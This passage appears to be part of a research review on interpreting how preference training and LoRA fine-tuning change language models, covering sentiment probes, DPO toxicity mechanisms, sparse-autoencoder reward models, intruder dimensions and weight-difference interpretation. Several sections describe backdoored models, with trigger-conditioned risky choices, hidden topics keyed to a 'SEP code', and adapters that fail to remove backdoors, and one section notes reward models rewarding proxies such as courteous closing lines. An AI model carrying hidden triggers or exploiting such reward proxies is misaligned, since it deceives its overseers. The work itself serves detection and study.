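The sentiment reward uses VADER, a list of words that ten people each rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). V is a word's average rating:

Reward = clip(⅕ × Σ V(word), −10, +10)

In the sentence "The cast is brilliant but the script is weak and the ending is terrible", "brilliant" is rated 2.8, "weak" −1.9 and "terrible" −2.1, and the other words count as zero. The sum is −1.2 and the reward is −0.24. Clipping rarely matters, since a text would need 17 uses of "great" (3.1 each) to reach the upper limit. The reward is itself a proxy for sentiment, because "great" adds 3.1 to the sum even in "not great".

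The analysis has six steps:

1. Compare each model's weights before and after training, and pick the five MLP layers that moved most. These were mostly the deepest.
2. Train two sparse autoencoders of different sizes on each of these layers. Features that appear in both are more likely to be real.
3. Build triples of positive, neutral and negative texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
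4. Run each text through the trained model and join the autoencoder outputs from all five layers into one long vector. Measure the distance from the neutral text's vector to the positive one, and to the negative one. Give the second distance a minus sign.
5. Train a probe to predict this signed distance from the vector. For sentiment the probe predicts a number, scaled to the range of the reward. For the other two objectives it predicts only positive or negative.
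6. Compare the probe's predictions with the true feedback.

### How well the probes matched the feedback

For sentiment, Marks and colleagues ranked words by predicted reward and by true reward, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of words is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none are.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
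|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

The Pythia-160m result is statistically significant, but a tau of 0.093 means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Marks and colleagues call this a high correlation. The other two results are indistinguishable from chance.

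The sign accuracies and tau values in the table are also hard to reconcile. If half the test words were positive and half negative, the Pythia-160m probe's sign accuracy would produce a tau well over 0.3, even with random order within each half. Either nearly all the ranked words had the same sign, or the two measurements used different words.

On the other two objectives the probes were almost perfect.

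| Model | Helpfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 99.97% | 99.88% |

To check the sentiment probes, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the autoencoder features and judge which were relevant to the training objective. They then measured how often these features were active when the probe predicted strongly positive feedback (above 3). They also removed the features from the model and measured the average reward of its continuations.

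| Model | Relevant features active | Average feature active | Reward before removal | Reward after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19.0% | 9.1% | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 19.7% | 4.1% | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 13.9% | 4.2% | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The paper describes the relevant features as two to three times as likely to be active, but the ratios it reports range from 2.1 to 4.8. Comparing these features with the average feature may exaggerate the difference, because features that never fire lower the average. A stricter comparison would check whether the same features are less active when the probe predicts negative feedback.

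### Does the probe measure what training taught?

The labels come from distances, and the distance between two activations reflects every difference between the texts. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, one for a word's rarity and one for its sentiment, with "okay" at (0, 0), "great" at (0, 3) and "marvelous" at (4, 3). "Great" is 3 away from "okay" and "marvelous" is 5 away, so "marvelous" would seem to carry much more positive feedback than "great" although their sentiment is the same. Marks and colleagues expect such errors to average out over many triples, but the effect of a property that consistently accompanies strong words, such as rarity, would not.

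The researchers decide which text in each triple is labelled positive. For the toxicity objective, they swapped the positive and negative texts because the training rewarded toxicity. A logistic probe can fit the swapped labels with no loss of accuracy by reversing the sign of its weights. Near-perfect scores therefore show that the activations distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not which of the two the model learned to prefer, and models trained towards opposite goals got almost the same scores.

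The distinction may not come from preference training. Marks and colleagues used only a probe with random weights as a baseline and did not probe the models before preference training. Pretrained models already represent sentiment, as Tigges and colleagues found in a GPT-2 of similar size, so a probe on untuned Pythia-160m might do just as well.

Choosing layers by how much their weights changed could also have left out layers that matter. This method excluded one of the six layers in Pythia-70m and seven of the 12 in Pythia-160m. The analysis included no attention heads in either model.

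GPT-4's descriptions are uncertain too. In a side experiment with a different sentiment reward, they mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of 50 features from the tuned Pythia-70m, compared with 13 of 50 from the base model. Marks and colleagues doubt that the base model has so many features for film opinions. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily describe a feature for criticism in general as specific to films.

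Intervening on the models by removing features lowered the reward by 5% in Pythia-70m and 13% in Pythia-160m, but did not lower it in GPT-Neo-125m. Without a comparison against removing the same number of random features, it is unclear whether the features mattered because of their content. It would be more informative to add or subtract the probe's direction while the base and tuned models generate text, and check whether the reward changes more than it does with random directions.

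A better test would change the reward. VADER's ratings mostly agree with ordinary usage, so a model could appear to have learned them when it had only learned that usage. Researchers could reverse the ratings of 100 words, train the model on the altered list, and see whether the probe's estimates reverse only for those words. If the model's word choices changed but the estimates did not, the probe would be detecting sentiment the model learned in pretraining.

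### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) came closer to the mechanism in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of toxicity that compared the weights and activations of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) before and after DPO.

They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that carried labels for toxicity. It used the residual stream after the last layer, averaged over the text, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then looked for MLP neurons that push the residual stream in the probe's direction. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

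MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

The vector vᵢ is what neuron i writes into the residual stream, and kᵢ sets how strongly it does so for input x. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The neurons whose vᵢ was closest to the probe's direction mostly raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

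For DPO they built 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 while the same probe steered it towards toxicity. The loss for a pair has the same form as a reward model's, but r comes from the model's own probabilities:

Loss = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)), where r = log(new probability / original probability)

Both values of r start at 0. If training raises the probability of the preferred text by a fifth and halves the probability of the rejected text, r₊ is 0.18 and r₋ is −0.69, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.35. The formula doesn't specify what was wrong with the rejected text, so the model can lower the loss through any difference between the two texts.

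DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 and raised perplexity slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights barely changed, with every weight matrix and vector, including those of the toxic neurons, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The activations changed more, and the toxic neurons fired less often.

Lee and colleagues explain this as a bypass. Suppose a toxic neuron has k = (1, 0) and the residual stream at some token is (2, 1), so k · x is 2 and the neuron writes about 1.95 times its vector v. If the residual stream shifts by (−2.5, 0), k · x becomes −0.5 and the neuron writes about −0.15 times v. The neuron is unchanged, but its input no longer triggers it. According to the paper, the shift comes from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. When the researchers made a few toxic neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it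 had started.

This is good evidence that the capability survived DPO. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by suppressing these particular neurons, because increasing the activation of swear-word neurons would probably increase toxicity in any version of the model. The design also favours the finding, since the same probe identified the toxic neurons and steered the generation of the rejected texts.

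### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested that second claim directly. They applied DPO with the same kind of data to GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then patched the original models by fixing each chosen neuron's activation at its average in the DPO model, and measured how far toxicity fell. The scores in the table come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

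| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Patch the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Patch all four neuron groups | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |

In GPT-2 medium, patching the 256 toxic neurons reproduced 0.080 of DPO's 0.335-point reduction, or 24%. A stricter selection of 59 neurons, all favouring tokens that GPT-4o judged toxic, reproduced 20%. In the other models, the 256 neurons reproduced between 2.5% and 16.5%. The contribution in GPT-2 medium is large for 0.26% of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons, but it leaves three quarters of the effect unexplained.

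Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts in a very large number of neurons. In GPT-2 medium, they found 57,501 neurons whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell after DPO. They sorted these into four groups by whether the neuron writes towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The sign matters because, under GELU, a neuron that is nearly off can have a small negative activation, which makes a neuron that writes away from toxicity push slightly towards it. Over half of the 57,501 neurons wrote away from toxicity and had negative activations before DPO.

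In GPT-2 medium, patching the positively activated neurons that write towards toxicity reproduced 41% of DPO's effect. Also patching the negatively activated neurons that write away from toxicity raised this to 98%. Patching all four groups of neurons exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and fell slightly short of it in the other two models. The researchers note that exceeding DPO's effect is unsurprising, because the patching left out the neurons that DPO pushed the other way.

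DPO's reduction in toxicity can also be approximated without any activations from the DPO model. Adjusting 55% of GPT-2 medium's MLP neurons by just 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity, lowered the toxicity score to 0.203, close to DPO's 0.210. The adjustment also lowered the F1 score for matching Wikipedia text from 0.193 to 0.183. The result still supports the idea that many tiny shifts are enough to reduce toxicity.

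The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both found that the weights barely changed and the toxic capability remained, and both describe a change spread over many neurons. They differ over whether this change works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons, and the patching evidence favours Yang and colleagues on that point. But their account has a weakness, since it treats toxicity as a single direction. When they split it into three, most neurons pushed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the neurons no longer fit neatly into the four groups.

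The Qwen2.5-1.5B results on following a passage partly fit this picture, because DPO also seemed to move activations along an existing direction. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* found more localised wrappers, and Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's pull towards the original model may spread the change out.

It is unclear whether GPT-2 medium learned the preference or a proxy for it. The probe's direction corresponds mostly to swear words, so the rejected texts were probably full of them, and a model could lower its loss by avoiding swear words while still producing polite insults. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect such narrow learning. Where a preferred and a rejected answer share tokens, their effects on the weights cancel. On 100 pairs of assistant replies, the vast majority of entries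 in a typical DPO gradient for GPT-2 medium were near zero. The remaining entries reflect any difference between the two answers, intended or not. Testing the DPO model on hostile text without swear words would show how far its learning extends beyond swearing.

### Later work with sparse autoencoders

A more recent comparison strengthens the case for probing the starting model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell preferred from rejected answers and found that the starting models already separated the two. GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, made the separation clearer. PPO left it about the same, and DPO made it less clear in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

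Llama-3.2-3B still scored higher after DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by a language model, with its average rising from 6.33 to 6.45. With 80 graded turns, the rise is too small to mean much, but the model had not become worse at giving answers the grader liked. How well a probe separates good answers from bad is therefore a poor measure of what preference training taught, which weakens the conclusions Marks and colleagues drew from their near-perfect probes.

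The autoencoder evidence from Sinha and colleagues is harder to use. They tracked one feature per model, and the feature numbers (such as 15132 in Llama) exceed the stated dictionary size of 4,096, so their description of the autoencoders must contain an error. They also ran no ablations or patching, and they describe their results as diagnostic. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a single feature dictionary jointly on a base model, a supervised version and a reinforcement-learning version of Qwen3-4B. Supervised training produced many features specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly changed the strength of shared features. This broadly agrees with the toxicity studies.

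Other researchers have studied the reward model, which is supposed to encode the preference. *SAFER* (2025) trains an autoencoder on a reward model's activations and looks for features that differ between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rates how relevant each feature is to safety. *SAFER* also tests the features, rather than only describing them, by using them to alter the preference data. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model. Of the ten most prominent features for a truthfulness task, it links four to judging whether a statement is correct. But those four have labels such as "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", which could describe a statement's tone as easily as its truth.

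Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward itself. They cut a Llama-3 model off partway through, pass the activation at the last token of an answer through an autoencoder's encoder, and compute

Reward = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a weight learned from human choices. Every reward therefore splits exactly into contributions from features. A feature that GPT-4o associated with harmful advice got a weight of −0.000877, and one that it associated with ethical considerations got +0.000706. If an answer activated them with strengths of 50 and 100, they would contribute −0.044 and +0.071.

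On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, the 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6, and a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 62.5. Replacing the trained encoder of the largest version with a random one lowered its score only to 68.4. Much of its accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the interpretable features.

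To test whether they could control the reward, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The reward rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. Changing a feature's weight changes the reward wherever the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety questions.

The example texts for individual features are less reassuring. The "ethical considerations" feature activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature for calculation and programming, which also has a positive weight, activates on a sentence that puts a final answer in a box. A reward model that gives higher scores for a courteous closing line or a boxed answer has learned a proxy. The score depends on the activation at the last token, so a line at the end of a response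 is in a good position to affect it. Adding the closing line to wrong answers and measuring the change in reward would show how much the model relies on this proxy.

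## What the weights of a small adapter reveal

DPO changed every weight matrix in GPT-2 medium by a tiny amount, so no small part of the model contained the whole change. A LoRA adapter is easier to study because it holds the whole change in relatively few weights, but it is hard to work out what those weights do when the model processes text.

### Reading the update

A rank-1 adapter has a single row A and a single column B. It multiplies each entry of its input x by the matching entry of A and sums the products. This sum, the adapter's response, sets how much of B it adds to the output. For example, suppose A = (1, −1), B = (0.5, 2) and the scaling constant is 1. The response is then the first entry of x minus the second, and the adapter adds 0.5 times the response to the first entry of the output and 2 times the response to the second.

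| Input x | Response | Vector the adapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 4) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | (−1, −4) |

The response here depends on the difference between the input's two entries, and the adapter's additions all lie on one line. The size and sign of a response mean little by themselves, because doubling A and halving B, or reversing the signs of both, leaves the model unchanged.

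The meaning of B depends on where the adapted matrix sends its output. If it writes to the residual stream, a researcher can see which tokens B promotes by comparing B with the vectors that turn activations into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. If the matrix produces an attention head's queries, B changes which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the logit lens is of little use.

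At higher ranks, A has several rows and B several columns, and reading them one at a time can mislead. Take the update with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It could come from an adapter in which B is that matrix and A is the identity, or from one in which the two are swapped. The model is the same in both cases, but the rows of A look quite different. The singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the ambiguity by writing the product as a sum:

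BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-1 update. The vector v determines which inputs the term responds to, u is the direction it writes, and the singular value σ is its strength. All these vectors have length 1, and the v vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the u vectors. In the example, the term with strength 3 reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71) and turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3). The term with strength 1 reads and writes along (0.71, −0.71) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

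A singular value gives the effect on an input of length 1, but real activations vary in length. If the model's inputs were ten times longer along the weaker direction than along the stronger one, the weaker term would add over three times as much. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies how to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. It argues that an adapter suppresses a backdoor only if its largest singular value is big enough and its main directions line up with the ordinary task and only weakly with the directions that respond to the trigger.

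### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

A rank-1 adapter has a single activation per token, so it can be used as a measuring device. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used adapters this way in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, far more than the other models discussed in detail so far. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Each of the 64 layers got seven rank-1 adapters, three in the MLP and four in attention, or 448 in total. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model.

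| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares in the last column are based on few questions. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean the rank-1 model got 15 right and the fully fine-tuned model 18. On GPQA-Diamond, the two models differed by two questions out of 198. Still, the adapters clearly produced most of the improvement.

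To interpret the responses, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages where each was strongest and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model judged 22% of the adapters to respond to one clear thing, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons. In an SAE trained on all 448 responses together, 62% of the features were judged clear.

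These descriptions show what the responses correlate with, not whether the model uses them. Switching off all the attention adapters made the model worse, but it still beat the starting model. Switching off all the MLP adapters did much more damage, and on one of the three tests the model fell below its starting score. The MLP adapters therefore matter as a group.

Steering with individual directions was inconclusive. It had no noticeable effect until the vector was more than 50 times its normal size, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work. The effect of such a large change may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. The gain may also depend on many small additions acting together, so that no single direction can reproduce it.

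### Adapters that act as steering vectors

The reasoning adapters responded to particular words and symbols, whereas a simpler adapter would add the same vector whatever the input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) reports adapters close to this in Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Out-of-context reasoning means that a fine-tuned model uses information that its training examples only implied. In one task, the model was trained on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then tested on whether it could name the city. In another, it learned to predict the output of an unnamed function and then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to pick either the risky or the safe option in a series of choices, then had to report its own attitude to risk.

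The adapters had rank 64, so they could write in up to 64 directions. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer and chose the best layer for each task, then ran the following test:

1. Take the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.
2. Record the vector that the adapter adds at each of the 40 tokens.
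3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, 780 in all, and drop the signs.

Nearly all the values were close to 1, so the adapter wrote along almost the same line for the training example and for Trafalgar. A rank-1 adapter would pass this test whatever it had learned, because it can write in only one direction. These adapters could write in 64 directions but used about one, which makes the result informative.

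The test does not show that the adapter adds the same vector at every token. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the test drops the signs, so an adapter could add a large vector at one token and a small or opposite one at another and still score 1. The test also leaves out the earliest tokens, where the added vectors sometimes became much longer.

They therefore tried replacing the adapter with a single vector, made by averaging the adapter's additions and scaling the result to their typical size. They added this vector regardless of the input. On the function task, it matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well. Training a vector directly, with no adapter, worked better. On every task except the backdoor task, a trained vector did as well as the LoRA adapters or better. For the city and function tasks, however, the researchers added the vector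 only at the tokens of the code name, so its position still depended on the input.

The backdoor task was less clear, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the cosine comparison. The model learned to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe one otherwise, and the out-of-context test was whether it could report having a backdoor. One fixed vector, added at the last token of every prompt, produced the right choice on nearly all new prompts of the trained kind, with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the queries at the last token, so that attention heads pick up information from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. But both the vector and LoRA did worse than the untrained model at reporting the backdoor, so the task doesn't show whether a fixed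 vector could support this kind of generalisation.

They explain this by proposing that the base model already represents the concept, such as caution or a particular city, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that moves activations towards it. The logit lens gives some support for this in the case of caution, where the tokens closest to the "safe" vector included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, though "clarinet" also made the top ten. For cities and functions, the tokens were unreadable. The vectors learned for the functions also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the activation for the real name minus the activation for the code name. Repeating the training with another random seed gave a vector with low cosine similarity to the first. Apparently several different directions can produce the same behaviour, so reading one of them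 does not identify the model's representation of the concept.

The cosine results also describe only single-layer adapters. When the researchers put adapters on all layers, as most people do, the model almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for cities and functions.

### New directions or old ones

If adapters push activations towards concepts that the base model already has, an SAE trained on the base model should describe what they add. K tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32. For each rank, at six layers, K subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained a new SAE on the differences. K then compared these SAEs with a published SAE for the base model.

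The published SAE reconstructed the activation differences with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46, which is worse than always predicting zero (an error of 1). The new SAEs had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on new texts. This gap may mean that the adapter writes in directions foreign to the base model, but the published SAE might fail even on familiar directions. It had only processed complete activations, and activation differences have a different size and average.

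K also searched the published dictionary for the closest match to each new feature. The typical new feature was no closer to the base model's features than a random direction would be. The median best match had a cosine of about 0.066. Each match is the best of 16,384 comparisons, and in 3,584 dimensions the best of that many random directions has a cosine of about 4/√3584, or 0.067. K concludes that there is a weak alignment because it compares the median with about 0, which is the expected cosine for a single random pair.

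That could be a stronger form of K's finding or an artifact of the method. Features that never become active stay close to their random starting directions, so a dictionary with many unused entries would give the same figure. K is also inconsistent about how many features are new, with over 99% in a table and about 65% in a figure heading. Repeating the comparison with only the features that fire often would help. The only pattern that looks secure is that the adapters' effect grew with depth, from an average length of about 18–22 at layer 5 to over 320 at layer 38, while rank made little difference to it.

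The weights can also be used to test whether a direction is new. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) applied the SVD to the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, instead of to the update alone. They compared each of the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. They call a vector an "intruder dimension" if its highest cosine similarity falls below a threshold.

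A vector can be dissimilar to every direction in a full set of perpendicular directions. For example, a vector spread evenly over 768 of them has a cosine of only 0.036 with each. Intruders are strong directions that mix the original ones without closely resembling any of them.

In both RoBERTa-base and LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuning with LoRA produced intruders and full fine-tuning almost never did, although the two methods were equally accurate on RoBERTa's classification tasks. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048, where the update was no longer really low-rank.

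To learn what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix and tested the model again. In LLaMA2-7B with rank-256 adapters, shrinking it to 30% of its strength lowered accuracy on the mathematics task by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting, the loss of performance on material unrelated to the fine-tuning. In a RoBERTa-base model, shrinking it to 70% removed a similar share without lowering accuracy. Shrinking original singular vectors of about the same strength made forgetting worse, so the effect is specific to intruders.

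The intruders are the most conspicuous mark LoRA leaves in these weights, but keeping them at full strength therefore adds little to the skill the model was trained on. The largest new direction is probably the wrong place to look for that skill. Intruders may still play some role in the task, since the reported reductions did not remove them entirely.

Despite the intruders, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones after one task, though some choices of the learning rate and the scaling constant α reversed this. RoBERTa-base models trained with LoRA on six tasks in a row accumulated intruders and lost earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones.

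### Later work on intruder dimensions

*VeFA* (2025) questions Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition of an intruder, which compares single vectors. An even mixture of five original vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would count as an intruder, even though the original matrix already used all five directions. *VeFA* instead defines an intruder relative to the whole subspace that the original matrix spans, so reordering or mixing the original vectors makes no difference. It also aims to link intruders to forgetting mathematically.

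Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, asked how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. They compute a critical strength θ for each weight matrix from the singular values of the original matrix. If an adapter's largest singular value, after scaling, is σ, an intruder should appear when someone multiplies the adapter by

s = θ / σ

With θ = 6 and σ = 4, for example, s is 1.5, so the adapter as trained (s = 1) should produce no intruder in that matrix. If σ were 8, s would be 0.75, and the intruder would already be present at s = 1.

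The formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. Xie and Alanwar point out that giving every matrix the median measured threshold of its own adapter did about as well, at 83%. The formula is more useful for telling which matrices will have an intruder, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With rank-256 adapters, the share of weight matrices with an intruder was 0% in OLMo-2-7B, between 8% and 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained with the same recipe, so LoRA does not inevitably produce intruders. Halving the learning rate for Mistral-7B cut the share to 27% and the rise in perplexity on unrelated text from 4.71 to 1.12, while accuracy on the mathematics task stayed at least as good.

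Xie and Alanwar also explain why full fine-tuning leaves so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B, it spread the change over roughly 385 directions, and the strongest new one reached a median of only 0.5% of the critical strength. LoRA concentrated comparable energy into no more directions than its rank. The differences in the spectrum therefore come from how each method distributes a change, and need not mean that the two models learned different things about the task.

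### Which parts of an adapter carry the effect

A typical adapter changes several matrices in every layer, so a researcher who wants to interpret it has to know where to start. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) looked for the parts that matter in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 500 million parameters and 24 layers. They put rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value projections and trained on four datasets: general instructions in Chinese, general instructions in English, programming tasks, and the general instruction set Dolly. Then they intervened on one component at a time, which they describe as path patching, and recorded how much the probability of the adapted model's preferred next token changed.

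Within attention, the value projections accounted for about 46% of the effect and the query and key projections for about 27% each, with little variation between datasets. The paper emphasizes that the values had the largest share, but queries and keys together accounted for slightly more than half, so the adapters changed both where heads attend (queries and keys) and what they pass on (values).

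MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect across whole blocks. None of them had an adapter, so they can only have passed on changes that began in attention. Much of this share was also present in the base model, where MLPs accounted for 56% to 60% on the three datasets with a comparison. A cleaner experiment replaced one block's output with the output it produced when the adapters were off, and left everything else adapted. This put the MLP share at 62% to 64%, about 4 to 6 points above the model without LoRA.

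The most important layers depended on the dataset. Zuo and colleagues listed the top seven layers for each of four datasets, and only layers 0, 1 and 2 appeared on every list. The lists for Chinese and English instructions had six layers in common. The list for programming tasks had only those three early layers in common with each of the two instruction lists, compared with about two for random sets of seven.

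Zuo and colleagues then tested whether adapting only the important layers is enough. They chose the layers with a method that needs less compute. They removed each layer's attention output and MLP output in the base model, before any fine-tuning, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Five of the top seven layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B were the same under both methods.

Adapting only some of the layers was enough on accuracy tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests with rank-16 adapters in 8 of its 28 layers, compared with 56.9% with adapters in every layer, and it also did better in mathematics. As with Mishra's targeted adapter in GPT-2, the all-layer baseline may have been poorly tuned, since both versions used the same learning rate. The analysis was about Qwen2.5-0.5B, which averaged 38.6% with adapters in 7 of its 24 layers and 37.1% with adapters in all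 of them. Guessing on these tests would average roughly 35%, so neither version had learned much and the gain is uninformative.

The subset was not enough for predicting text. The table gives a 36-layer model's perplexity on the Chinese instructions; lower is better.

| Layers with adapters | Chosen by ablation | First layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 16.42 |
| 24 | 7.91 | 7.92 | 8.36 |
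| 32 | 6.32 | 6.03 | 6.30 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Choosing 12 layers by ablation clearly beat choosing them at random, which is better evidence than Mishra's experiment provided. But perplexity was more than twice as high as with all 36 layers, and with 32 layers, choosing by ablation no longer helped. Multiple-choice tests may need changes in only a few places, while writing in a particular style and language seems to draw on the whole model. Zuo and colleagues did not test summarisation, but expect it could depend on different layers.

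### Training a model to describe its own change

Instead of reading the numbers, one can try to get the model to report what they do. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, propose a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They fine-tune one base model thousands of times, each time towards a known change, and then train a second adapter that works on top of all the results. With the second adapter attached, each fine-tuned model should answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, q the question and yᵢ the right answer, the DIT adapter D minimises the average of

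−log P(yᵢ | q), computed by Mᵢ with D attached

The fine-tuned models stay fixed during this training. D can lower the loss over thousands of them only by using whatever differs between them.

To study hidden behaviours, the researchers made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each caused the model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the message began with a "SEP code" whose first three digits were correct. They trained the rank-16 DIT adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

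For news, they trained 8,860 rank-8 adapters, each on 100 short stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. No story contained the event's headline as a sentence. The DIT adapter had to produce the headline, and they again tested it on 100 adapters not used in its training.

| Method | Hidden topic, Qwen3-4B | News headline, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topic, Gemma3-4B | News headline, Gemma3-4B |
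|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| DIT adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| DIT adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |

Both models have about 4 billion parameters. DIT worked very well on the task it was trained for. On hidden topics, it did about as well as asking the fine-tuned model 20 questions with the secret code included, even though DIT did not have the code. It also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the message, scoring 4.66 and 4.58. The DIT adapter trained on rank-1 changes could describe changes of higher rank. It also did well on models with changes to all their weights, clearly in Gemma3-4B and less so in Qwen3-4B.

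The news result is close to summarisation, since DIT recovers the common point of 100 stories from weights alone. However, a single language model wrote all the headlines and stories, and a fine-tuned model will readily write a story about its event when asked for one, so the event is easy to extract. DIT did better than asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarising it, mainly because those stories included extra details that ended up in the headline.

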